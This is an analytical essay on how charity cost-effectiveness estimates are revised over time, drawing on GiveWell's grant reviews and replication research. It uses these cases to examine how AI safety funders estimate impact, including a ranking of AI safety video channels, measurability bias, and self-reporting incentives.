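A new trial settled whether No Lean Season, a programme in Bangladesh, worked. Evidence Action, an American charity, lent poor rural families a small sum so that one member could travel to find work in the hungry months before harvest. In the first large trial, in 2008, the offer raised the share of families who sent someone away by 22 percentage points. GiveWell named the programme a top charity in 2017. A trial that year, at a much larger scale, found no effect on migration, and Evidence Action ended the programme in 2019. Later research suggested that loan officers had tended to offer loans to people who would have travelled anyway. The original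 finding could therefore have been right about the loans but a poor guide to a programme in which other people chose the borrowers.

### The rising cost of saving a life

GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life with malaria nets also rose, from about $2,300 in 2012 to $3,400 in 2013. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) estimates that a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo will avert 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

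This is weaker evidence of early optimism than it seems. American consumer prices have risen by more than 40% since 2012, so $2,300 then is worth about $3,300 today, and inflation alone accounts for more than half of the increase. The grants also cover different places and far larger sums, and funders tend to take the cheapest opportunities first. The first estimate could have been wrong, or it could have been right about a cheaper opportunity that no longer exists.

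### What GiveWell found when it reviewed its grants

Critics tend to choose estimates that look too high, so a list of famous cases will overrepresent estimates that later fell. GiveWell's *lookbacks*, which compare a grant's expected results with what seems to have happened, are the closest thing to a systematic count. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, says that as far as he knows, such reviews are extremely rare among funders.

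The first two reviews appear in GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*. GiveWell then reviewed Evidence Action's work in its *Lookback* on chlorine dispensers and its *Lookback* (2025) on iron supplements. In *From ~5x Cash to ~16x Cash*, Tony Senanayake (2026) describes the review of Fortify Health, the Indian charity he works for. The table gives cost-effectiveness as a multiple of GiveWell's older estimate for cash transfers.

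| Grant | First estimate | Later estimate | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives (payments for childhood vaccination, Nigeria) | 11 | 25 | Each child cost about $20 instead of $40 |
| Helen Keller Intl (vitamin A, Nigeria) | 24 | 2 to 11 | Less vitamin A deficiency, and more children receiving supplements anyway |
| Chlorine dispensers (Kenya, Uganda, Malawi) | 7 | 5, then lower | Fewer people used them |
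| Iron supplements (India) | 12 | 8 | New data on coverage, and new guesses about coverage without the grant |
| Fortify Health (iron in flour, India) | 5 | 12 | Lower costs, and benefits that the first model left out |

Two other grants performed about as well as expected. One paid for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the other helped Tanzania's government supply a medicine for pneumonia.

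If the dispensers achieved a third of what GiveWell first expected, as later surveys suggest, the typical size of the seven revisions is 0.38 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2.4. The reviews show large errors in both directions. On a log scale, the average revision was a fall of about 18%, which could easily be chance with only seven grants.

Adding up the lives saved gives an equally unstable result. GiveWell expected the New Incentives grant to avert 4,300 deaths and now thinks it averted 7,900. For the part of the Helen Keller grant it reviewed, the estimate fell from 2,200 to 450. The combined estimate for these two grants is 28% higher than predicted. GiveWell expected the dispensers to avert another 9,000 deaths. Counting a third of those, or 3,000, makes the total for all three grants 27% lower than predicted.

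The reviews can also be wrong. GiveWell published its first two reviews on 9 July 2025 and found a mistake 12 days later. It had said that all its funding for New Incentives would avert about 27,000 deaths, and it corrected this to about 45,000.

### Dispensers that fewer people used

The chlorine dispensers show how an estimate can pass a check and still be wrong. In 2022, GiveWell granted Evidence Action $65 million to install and maintain chlorine tanks beside village water sources, where people add a dose to each container they fill. GiveWell had projected that 55% of households would use them, and Evidence Action's own monitoring in 2023 found that 56% did.

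The first evidence of a problem came from a separate GiveWell-funded study in Kenya, which covered some of the same villages and found much less chlorine in people's water. Evidence Action then surveyed 69 villages and concluded that its monitoring had overstated the number of users in Kenya and that the true figure was about 40% lower. GiveWell explains that its original model had already subtracted 10% in case the monitoring was too favourable. GiveWell now assumed a 25% reduction for Uganda and Malawi while it waited for independent surveys there.

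Those surveys found 70% fewer people with chlorinated water than the monitoring had shown. Evidence Action explains in *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* that its method of choosing households tended to miss people who didn't use the dispensers, and that the staff who collected the data worked closely with those running the programme. Supervisors had phoned some households again and checked locations and times, which could confirm that a survey had taken place but not that it had reached the right people.

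GiveWell decided not to renew its funding in the two countries. Its *Podcast Episode 25* says the original grant was still the right decision given what GiveWell knew in 2022, but that GiveWell should have paid for independent checks sooner. All of its recent water grants include these checks.

GiveWell had suspected the error, knew its direction and adjusted for it twice, but both adjustments were far too small. An evaluator who reduces an uncertain input by 10% or 25% may feel cautious and still be far from the true value.

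### When the number changes but the programme doesn't

Some revisions are weak evidence of whether the first estimate was a good prediction. In 2024, GiveWell raised its estimate for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor families, to three or four times its previous level. The new figure did not change how much the cash had helped earlier recipients. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) presents the increase as the result of a new look at the evidence, and GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* describes benefits to people in nearby villages, whose incomes rise when recipients spend their money locally.

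An outside review, Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell’s numbers*, had instead proposed changes that would have lowered GiveWell's estimates for both cash and malaria nets, the latter by 29%. A list of objections doesn't show whether the next revision will raise or lower an estimate, because critics may look for overstated benefits and miss benefits the evaluator left out.

GiveWell also uses the value of cash transfers as the unit for measuring all other programmes. A programme rated at 10 times the old value of cash is only 2.5 to 3.3 times as good as cash under the new estimate, although its own effects are the same. GiveWell has kept the old value as its unit for now, which prevents an apparent sharp drop in all its other estimates.

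Fortify Health's improvement came from changes in both the programme and GiveWell's model. Between 2022 and 2025, the programme's cost per person fell from $0.86 to $0.26 a year. But GiveWell also began to include two more benefits in its model, fewer newborn deaths and a greater capacity for physical work, as Senanayake acknowledges. Funding decisions can also change for reasons unrelated to the programme or the model. GiveWell raised its minimum standard for grants from between 5 and 8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers to about 10 times, because it had less money than expected relative to the opportunities available. The higher standard alone would have ruled out most of the dispenser grant.

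Different evaluators sometimes reach similar estimates. In 2022, Coefficient Giving found that, using its own methods, it rated the same grants only 18% more highly than GiveWell did. But the two organisations may rely on the same trials and the same disease figures, so they could agree and both be wrong.

### Results that don't carry over

Evidence from outside charity shows a larger gap between published results and later ones. In 2022, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared two sets of trials of nudges, which are small changes such as a reworded letter or a reminder. In trials published in academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points. Two teams that work with American government bodies ran the other 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, and the average increase was 1.4 points.

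The published and government trials tested different nudges, so the sixfold gap doesn't mean that each published nudge lost five-sixths of its effect when a government tried it. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to journals preferring striking results, a problem made worse by small trials. The government teams, by contrast, had reported all their trials, including the disappointing ones. Most of the rest of the gap came from differences between the nudges.

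In 2020, the economist Eva Vivalt examined how well a programme's result in one place predicts its result in another, using about 15,000 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme. For a typical combination of programme and outcome, one study's result correctly predicted whether another study would find a positive or negative effect only 61% of the time. Government-run programmes also had smaller effects than those run by charities or researchers. A funder who repeats a programme somewhere else may therefore get a different result, even if the original trial was accurate.

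### Advising governments, the closest parallel to AI safety

Many AI safety projects try to change what a company or government does, and a few of GiveWell's grants do the same. Since 2019 GiveWell has recommended about $120 million for *technical assistance*, in which a charity advises a government on the government's health programme. GiveWell (2026) reviewed five of these technical assistance programmes, with grants totalling about $45 million. It concluded that they had broadly met their aims, but was highly uncertain because it couldn't tell what the governments would have done without help.

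Evidence Action advised some Indian states on an iron supplement programme for children. Surveys it commissioned found that the share of children receiving supplements rose by 34 percentage points in those states. Government data showed a rise of 17 points there, and a similar rise in states that had received no advice. Taken literally, the government data suggest that the advice achieved nothing, though GiveWell distrusts those data and Evidence Action had deliberately chosen states where anaemia was common.

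GiveWell's review put the grant at 8 times the value of cash, with a middle range of 2 to 16. Another GiveWell team, which was deciding whether to renew the grant, put it at 19 times, partly because it made different assumptions about the grant's effect on coverage. GiveWell had also made five forecasts about the grant, each with 60% or 80% confidence, and all five came true. Most were about whether surveys would be completed or what GiveWell itself would later decide, so they provide little evidence of how many children avoided anaemia because of the grant.

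GiveWell found a partial solution in Tanzania. The share of clinics that stocked the pneumonia medicine rose from about 50% to 90%, but the government already wanted to increase supplies, so reviewers compared the medicine with others that the grant didn't cover. Stocks of those also rose, but more slowly, which suggests that the advice made some difference. An AI safety funder could similarly compare a safety practice that its grantee promoted to AI companies with practices that nobody promoted. This would be weak evidence, since a company may adopt the promoted practice first because it was already the most attractive.

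### Does the record tell us anything about AI safety estimates?

The argument for drawing a lesson is that evaluators found these errors only because they had something to compare the estimates with. The 2006 deworming figure conflicted with official disease statistics, a second trial in Bangladesh contradicted the first, and an unrelated study happened to overlap with the dispensers. AI safety has few such checks. No official total would expose a hundredfold error in the estimated share of AI risk that a research programme addresses.

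GiveWell's revisions also give a rough idea of how much error to expect. They were typically 0.38 orders of magnitude, in a field with trials, surveys and full-time evaluators. True errors are probably larger, because the reviews kept many of the original assumptions. For the invented research programme, treating the errors in the five factors as independent gave a spread of 0.68 orders of magnitude. That is less than twice GiveWell's typical revision, which seems optimistic for a programme whose main inputs are all guesses.

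It is harder to conclude that AI safety estimates are too high on average. The charities in this record attracted attention because their first estimates were high, and the optimizer's curse predicts that such estimates will tend to fall. A fall in this group is therefore little evidence about estimates that weren't selected for being high. Several revisions also came from changes in costs or methods, or from a decision to count more benefits.

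GiveWell's estimates for its grants may have fallen so little on average because it had already discounted the evidence before making the grants. Its deworming estimate would have been about eight times as high if it had taken the Kenyan trial at face value. Many AI safety estimates have not been discounted this way, and the Center for AI Safety described most of its inputs as first guesses. Such estimates are more like the 2006 deworming figure or the published results for nudges than a GiveWell estimate. A funder therefore has some reason to expect an AI safety estimate to fall, unless the evaluator has already made similar discounts.

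The record of charity evaluation doesn't provide a multiplier for correcting AI safety estimates. Applying the deworming trial's 0.13 to the invented programme would raise its cost from $5.6 million to about $43 million per basis point, while applying the New Incentives revision would lower it to about $2.5 million. Neither adjustment has any connection with AI research, since the first reflects what GiveWell believed about deworming's effect on wages and the second reflects the cost of enrolling a child in northern Nigeria.

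The causes of the errors are more useful to know than their sizes. An AI safety funder could find a mistake like GiveWell's about New Incentives by checking the accounts, and a mistake like the one about the dispensers by paying someone independent to find out what a fellowship's graduates are doing. With Helen Keller Intl, GiveWell had overestimated how common vitamin A deficiency was, and new data from Nigeria corrected the estimate. The equivalent mistake in AI safety would be to overestimate the chance of a catastrophe, which no survey can measure.

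## Do quantitative estimates favour work that is easy to measure?

GiveWell could correct its estimate for the chlorine dispensers because researchers could test people's water. An evaluator of AI safety work can similarly count a fellowship's graduates or a video's viewers, but has little to count when a think tank advises a minister. If evaluators mostly estimate what they can count, their results may favour countable work more than its value justifies. A public ranking of video channels shows how this *measurability bias* can arise.

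### A ranking of AI safety videos

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) scored ten channels and podcasts. Chen works at Manifund, a charity that funds AI safety projects, and Abramovitch chooses some of its grants. They described the ranking as early work towards a "GiveWell for AI safety". They started with communications because it is easier to assess than policy or technical research, and with YouTube because its metrics were the easiest to gather.

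Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

adjusted minutes per dollar = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm ÷ cost

| Weight | What it represents | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Audience (Qa) | How much it matters that these particular people watch | 1 for a random person from anywhere in the world, and usually 1 to 10 for a channel |
| Fidelity (Qf) | How well the video conveys an important message | 1 for an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber |
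| Alignment (Qm) | How close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread | −1 to 1 |

Abramovitch set the weights after watching many of the videos and talking to Chen and others. To set the fidelity weight, an evaluator asks how many minutes of a video they would trade for one minute of Miles's. If the answer is two, the weight is 0.5. The alignment weight explicitly depends on the evaluator's values. Someone who most wants viewers to change careers, and thinks a call to pause AI is half as useful, would give the call to pause a weight of 0.5.

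Miles received an audience weight of 12, three times that of Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. But Abramovitch had met most of the 50 at a venue and a social event in San Francisco, which he conceded skewed the sample towards people already close to AI safety.

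Abramovitch and Chen used creators' own viewing data where they could get it, and otherwise generally assumed that the average viewer watches a third of a video. They counted unpaid work as a cost and subtracted a channel's revenue from its costs, so a channel that broke even would have an infinite score, whatever its videos achieved. The subtraction tripled the score of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, which they estimated had costs of $750,000 and revenue of $500,000.

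Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar. Promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 after tripling the figure for a mostly American audience. None of these benchmarks includes the cost of making the video. The comparison suggests that good channels get attention cheaply, but it doesn't measure how much that attention reduces AI risk. Chen said he was more confident in the relative rankings than in what one adjusted minute is worth.

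### Errors in the easy part

The numbers that were supposedly easiest to gather were soon disputed. Michaël Trazzi, who makes short TikTok clips and longer videos about AI safety, commented on Abramovitch and Chen's post that their viewing figure for his clips was about ten times too low. He also said they should count only the four weeks he had worked on a Manifund grant, at $2,000 a week, for a cost of $8,000 instead of $24,000. With both corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389.

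Abramovitch defended his cost figure, though he thought it should be slightly higher, at $26,000 for 13 weeks. He had counted everyone's unpaid time as a cost, because otherwise creators could raise their scores by not paying themselves. Trazzi later accepted $26,000 for the calculation and counted 4.15 million minutes of viewing, which gives about 160 minutes per dollar.

Trazzi described the figures of 18 and 389 as quality-adjusted, but both appear to be raw minutes per dollar. Abramovitch gave the clips a combined quality weight of 0.1, while Trazzi estimated 1.0 after halving an earlier figure. The table applies both weights to each version of the data.

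| Version | Viewing minutes | Cost | Raw minutes per dollar | Adjusted, weight 0.1 | Adjusted, weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.43 million | $24,000 | 18 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Trazzi's first correction | 3.1 million | $8,000 | 389 | 39 | 389 |
| Trazzi's later count with Abramovitch's cost | 4.15 million | $26,000 | 160 | 16 | 160 |

Better data settled most of the disagreement about viewing time, but the result still depends on whose weight is used. In the last row, the clips rank among the good channels under Trazzi's weight, but under Abramovitch's they are barely better than paying strangers to watch.

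The ranking also compared the cost of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, about $500,000, with 17 million views for the institute's whole channel, while Trazzi counted about 1 million for the podcast alone. Miles calculated that the ranking understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, because it put his funding at $1 million instead of about $300,000 and left out his videos for Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up. These disputed errors are much larger than GiveWell's typical revision, a factor of about 2.4, even though views and costs can be looked up.

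### What is a minute of viewing worth?

The formula gives the same value to one person watching for 100 minutes as to 100 similar people watching for one minute each. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, objected that the hundredth minute probably matters far less to a viewer than the first. When he ranked the channels again by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217, followed by 80,000 Hours' channel AI in Context with 36, while Miles had 7. When he combined views and viewing time using a geometric mean, AI in Context came first and Trazzi's clips fell to fifth.

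Abramovitch replied that people rarely act after watching a one-minute video, and that value falls only slightly with each further minute. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, gave some support for this when he said that a view of a short clip earns 10 to 100 times less from advertising than a view of a long video. But advertisers care about sales, which may be a poor guide to whether a video introduces someone to a new idea. Chen wanted to estimate how quickly the value falls but pointed out that creators can't see how many different people watch their videos. The available data therefore make it easier to use a formula that treats every minute alike, even if nobody thinks that is quite right.

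Trazzi (2025) made a broader objection in a follow-up post, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, arguing that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act. In May 2025, a small channel called Siliconversations published a video urging viewers to email their political representatives about AI risk. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A video that Rational Animations made with the campaign group ControlAI had 1.4 million views but, from what Trazzi had heard, led to many fewer emails.

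The two videos would therefore swap places if they were ranked by emails instead of views. Trazzi proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks, as well as by the three quality weights. But he warned that this could be short-sighted, because another video might be the first step in a career change that takes years. Because emails are also easy to count, a formula based on them would favour campaign videos over technical explainers, much as the original formula favours long viewing times.

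Surveys can measure something somewhat closer to the intended result. In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's post, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, reported that on average 22% of people who saw its media work lastingly changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk. Such surveys measure persuasion directly, but an evaluator still has to judge how valuable it is to change someone's mind.

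80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, is very unsure how much an hour spent watching its videos is worth. It thinks that hour could reasonably be worth anywhere from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people it most wants to reach and probably engage less deeply, but they are also less likely to have found its work otherwise. Its first two long videos for AI in Context cost $0.11 and $0.39 per hour of viewing, including staff time. The equivalent of an hour's reading therefore cost between $0.33 and $33 for the first video and between $1.17 and $117 for the second. The charity considers even the high end cheap compared with some of its other programmes. But it has little data on who watches or whether they change their behaviour, so the hundredfold range is a matter of judgement.

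### Work that gets no estimate

Work that is easy to count has an advantage because it is more likely to be scored at all. Abramovitch and Chen planned to cover podcasts, books and articles next, and eventually to compare communications with training programmes, lobbying and research. In April 2026, a commenter on Trazzi (2025), *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked Chen whether Manifund had published anything of the kind. Chen pointed to the video ranking and said that Manifund had no other pieces in the pipeline.

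A donor who chooses AI safety projects by their published cost-effectiveness scores might therefore fund the top-scoring video channel. That channel could be an excellent choice, but the donor hasn't compared it with a think tank or a laboratory, and the lack of estimates for those doesn't show that their work is worse.

Some AI safety work lacks quantitative estimates partly because its impact is difficult to estimate. In a comment on Trazzi's post, Dickens pointed out that such estimates would need made-up inputs. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, added that estimates in this field go out of date quickly. A research topic can lose its appeal within a few years, and an organisation that works mainly with one political party may become much less useful after an election.

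### Benefits that count as zero

Even when a project gets an estimate, that estimate can be too low if the formula omits some of the project's benefits, because omitting a benefit has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero.

The Center for AI Safety's QARYs, for example, give no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. If a programme persuades an average research scientist to leave a standard safety topic and advise a legislature, the model records a loss of about one QARY for each year of peak research. The loss is the same whether the adviser helps to write an important law or does nothing useful.

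Suppose two $200,000 courses each recruit ten people who would otherwise have worked on irrelevant topics. All ten graduates of the first course do a year of standard safety research at full productivity. Six graduates of the second do the same, while the other four spend the year on AI policy. Before any discount for time, the first course scores 10 QARYs and the second scores 6. If a year of policy work is worth two research years, the second course is worth 14 research years and should rank first. If a year of policy work is worth one research year, the courses are equally good.

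The Center acknowledged this limitation and suggested setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods. Any such rate would be a guess, but leaving the other goods out sets their rate at zero, which is also a guess and is hard to defend for someone who thinks that AI policy matters at all. An evaluator who can't choose a rate can at least report the break-even rate, which is one in this example.

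The same omission can make a project look too good, because harms left out of the formula also count as zero. For instance, a video might inspire some viewers to help build more powerful AI systems, and an estimate based on minutes watched wouldn't include that harm.

### When the score becomes the goal

Grantees may also change what they do if funders reward the score. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem for a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers paid this way may work harder but spend less time encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

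In the relevant version of the model, the worker's pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. Time and attention are limited, so extra effort on one task makes effort on the others harder. Without a bonus, the worker still puts in some effort and is willing to divide it as the employer asks. A bonus for one task makes the worker put in more effort overall but spend all of it on that task.

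Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, a fixed wage is best, even if the worker doesn't mind uncertain pay.

Suppose the staff of a fellowship have 40 hours a week to divide between recruiting fellows, which the funder can count, and mentoring them, which it can't. Suppose also that the benefit is the square root of the product of recruiting hours and mentoring hours, so there is no benefit if either task gets no time.

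| Arrangement | Recruiting hours | Mentoring hours | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grant | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bonus for recruits, staff care only about the bonus | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus for recruits, staff still care about mentoring | 45 | 5 | 15 |

In the last row, the staff work ten more hours and spend over twice as long on recruiting, but the benefit falls by a quarter. A funder who looked only at the number of recruits would conclude that the bonus had worked.

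The result depends on how the tasks interact. If recruiting better fellows made mentoring easier, rewarding recruitment could improve both tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. A funder could pay one contractor for each video translated and give a research group an unconditional grant.

An AI safety grant is usually more like a fixed wage than a bonus, but grantees who expect the funder to look at their score before renewing the grant have a similar incentive to workers paid a bonus. Abramovitch said he was slightly worried that creators would pursue his metric at the expense of its purpose. There is no sign yet that his ranking has had this effect, but creators do respond to audience figures. Trazzi, for example, used to film more of his own material. He began cutting clips from other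 people's interviews when he ran out of footage, and continued because the clips reached far more people. He still thinks that, other things equal, original work should score higher because it changes more minds.

### Do AI safety grants lean towards measurable work?

These mechanisms could distort funding only if funders rely on the scores. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* provides the clearest apparent evidence that funding favours easily measured work. It examined Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical research and identified $28 million, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Funding for all other technical work had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

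This is weak evidence of measurability bias. The analysis took a few hours, classified most grants by name alone and contains acknowledged errors. More importantly, a benchmark measures an AI system, not how much the benchmark's grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Estimating that reduction in basis points is no easier for a new benchmark than for a theoretical paper.

Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said that its technical funding was also limited because it had too few staff to assess technical proposals and had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. This suggests that the fall in other funding had causes besides a preference for measurable results, though it doesn't explain why evaluations received such a large share.

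Staff backgrounds may also influence what funders support. Some advocates of political campaigning complain that AI safety funders prefer academic policy research to lobbying because grantmaking teams include far more researchers than campaigners. Counting the bills a lobbyist gets introduced is at least as easy as measuring a policy paper's influence, so if these advocates are right, funders prefer research because it is familiar, not because it is easier to measure.

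Current grants provide considerable evidence against a general tilt. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes several large funders of work that has no obvious metric:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, relying on twelve part-time recommenders. The priorities of Jaan Tallinn, one of its two donors, include liability laws, limits on the speed of AI development and off-switches.
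- The Astralis Foundation planned to reach about $100 million in 2026. It supports international cooperation on AI safety in Asia and AI governance in Europe.
- Macroscopic Ventures has only one named AI programme, which is governance.
- The Corrigibility Research Fund supports early research on making AI systems accept correction. It gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

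Smaller grants follow the same pattern. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, granted $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, arguing that the field had built expertise but lacked the political and organisational support to protect and use it. Using estimates doesn't seem to rule out such grants. A Longview Philanthropy employee commented on Trazzi's post that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates while looking for opportunities in technical research, training and policy.

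Video, by contrast, has detailed public metrics but receives little money. Rational Animations had spent about $4.4 million, more than the other channels in the ranking combined, so all the ranked channels together had spent less than $9 million over the whole period Abramovitch and Chen examined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about seven times as much in one round.

These examples don't rule out a smaller bias in funding decisions. A funder might support some policy work and still reject the least measurable proposals, or ask for countable targets before approving them. To test this, researchers would need to compare rejected and successful applications of similar quality. The published estimates clearly favour measurable work, but there is little evidence that this bias determines where most of the money goes. The largest funders have their own staff to look beyond public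 rankings, but the bias could affect more funding if many new donors used those rankings to choose projects.

### The case for estimating anyway

Refusing to score work that is hard to measure is also a problem, because nobody can then compare it with other work. Abramovitch complained that AI safety funding rests largely on general arguments about the importance of the future, with little attention to which projects achieve more for the money. Even if AI safety is the most important cause, a wasteful project uses money that a better one could have had. Dickens has doubts about the possible results, but he thinks quantitative estimates are underrated and that people should put more effort into quantifying their beliefs.

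The video ranking shows some benefits of publishing estimates. A reader was astonished to learn that Rational Animations had spent over $4 million, and compared that with the cost of AI in Context's first video. Creators supplied better data once they saw the wrong figures, and Trazzi could challenge a weight of 0.1 because Abramovitch had published it. He could not have challenged a funder's private judgment that short clips were nearly worthless.

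This defence is most persuasive when an evaluator includes the unmeasured alternatives, however roughly. At 200 adjusted minutes per dollar, the $100,000 that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience received would have bought 20 million adjusted minutes of video. A funder can ask whether the think tank's advice is worth more than that much public attention. The answer is still a judgement, but the think tank is no longer at a disadvantage simply because its work is hard to measure, and its supporters have to explain what they expect it to achieve.

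## Who produces the estimates, and what are their incentives?

Most published claims about the impact of AI safety projects come from the organisations running them. The people who know most about a think tank's influence, for example, usually work there, and their salaries may depend on what they tell funders about it. A few organisations hire outside evaluators, and a few independent writers try to compare projects across the field. Funders make their own assessments but rarely publish them.

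### Organisations that assess themselves

MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors, publishes more about its results than most. Its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, which had 63 participants, lists what participants might have done otherwise. In a separate survey of former participants, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. But only 46% responded, so even if all their answers were correct, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. And 30% said they would have taken part without being paid, which suggests that some would have been determined enough to find another way into the field.

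Other claims appear in texts meant to attract applicants or donors. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, writes in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy work, reported a figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in a donation appeal. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses and has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining an impactful role.

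These figures may be accurate, but they don't measure counterfactual impact. Suppose 90% of a programme's alumni find jobs in the field and 60% would have done so anyway. The programme then accounts for 30 percentage points. If employers would have filled half of those jobs with someone equally good, the field gains only 15 points. Of 17 training programmes in 2026, none had published a comparison with rejected applicants, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

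### An evaluation that the organisation paid for

AI Safety Camp, in which small teams work on a research project with a mentor, paid the consultancy Arb Research to assess the camp. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) tracked 101 people from three online camps. Afterwards, 21 of them published on AI for the first time. Eight of the 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field and had plausibly changed career because of the camp. In a survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. From this evidence, Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp.

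| Cost of a camp for 100 people | Share who become researchers | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 10% | $6,000 |
| $60,000 | 5% | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | $30,000 |
| $300,000 | 5% | $60,000 |

Arb disclosed that its two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. The directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the assessment before publication. Leech appears in the assessment as a typical researcher the camp produced.

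Because Arb published the data, readers can adjust for this conflict themselves. The assessment also includes a much less favorable calculation, which assumes that the camp changed the career of nobody who ignored the survey. The share is then 4 out of 249, or 1.6%, and a new researcher costs about $37,000 to $187,000. Publication also led to a correction. Holton told a reader that the camp might produce 333 QARYs per $1 million, then learned that the Center for AI Safety discounts later research by 20% a year. After applying that discount and counting only half of the new researchers as scientists, Holton lowered the estimate to about 75 and expected the true figure to be even lower.

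### Private analyses and independent writers

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, believes that Coefficient Giving has investigated the programme's impact several times in great detail, but it has published none of this work. When a funder doesn't publish its investigations, other donors must either trust it or investigate from scratch. Longview promotes its Emerging Challenges Fund, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, as a way for donors to avoid having to investigate organisations themselves. Giving What We Can has evaluated that fund, but disclosed that it had started the fund, asked Longview to manage it and written its publicity.

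Some funders are more open. Founders Pledge publishes its reasons for several 2026 grants, including its view that political support for Britain's AI Security Institute has weakened. A reader who follows British politics can dispute that view, even without a figure for the grant's impact.

Few independent writers have attempted comparisons. A blogger called Larks reviewed AI safety charities every year until 2021, but without concrete measures of impact. Sempere built some cost-effectiveness models in 2021. More recently, Abramovitch and Chen ranked video channels, though both help a charity make grants in the same field.

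### How selection inflates the estimates

Published estimates can be biased even if every evaluator is honest, because organisations can choose which results to release. Suppose 100 programmes are equally good and each gets an unbiased estimate, with errors as wide as those for the invented research programme. If only the programmes with above-average results publish them, the typical published estimate will be almost three times the true value. A training programme could privately compare its alumni with rejected applicants and invite an outsider to repeat the work only if the result was favourable. To prevent this, the programme and the evaluator can publish their measures of success and their method before either looks at the data.

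People's career choices create a separate bias. Suppose the general population's median estimate of AI risk is 1%, and about two-thirds of people give answers between 0.3% and 3%. If only those above 3% consider working on AI safety, the median among them will be about 5%. Those people then write most of the impact estimates. This bias arises even if nobody exaggerates or has anything to gain. Its presence doesn't show that 5% is wrong, since some people join the field because they have studied the question more closely.

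Funders who rely on estimates also give applicants a reason to choose favourable inputs. The invented programme narrowly misses Sempere's bar, but it would meet it if the applicant estimated the chance that AI developers adopt the result at 31% instead of 30%, and no reviewer could show that 31% was dishonest. Raising all five factors by a fifth would make the programme look 2.5 times as good. A funder who expected this could divide every estimate by 2.5, but that would penalise applicants who hadn't inflated their estimates and encourage them to inflate the next ones.

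*We Don't Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates*, a 2026 forum post, describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which donors want safety but researchers gain by presenting whatever they do as safety work. Lewars (2026), in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, gives an example of flattering reporting after a grant. A grantee presented its 20 policy recommendations as a success. When Lewars's firm, which advises donors, asked for more detail, the grantee said that governments had fully or partly adopted only 20% of them. The original figure was accurate, but it didn't show how many recommendations were adopted.

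### Suspicious convergence

An organisation's analysis may conclude that the work it already does is also the best use of new money. Gregory Lewis, who defended precise estimates, calls such findings *suspicious convergence*. He gives the example of an opera lover who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When a friend says she cares about human welfare, he argues that the opera is best for that too.

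Lewis accepts that options that are good for one goal are often good for another. Fast runners tend to throw further than slow ones, but the fastest runner is rarely also the best thrower. When there are many options and the two goals are only moderately correlated, the best option for one goal will probably not be the best for the other. It is less surprising for one option to be best for both if there are few options, if the goals are closely correlated, or if that option is far ahead of the rest.

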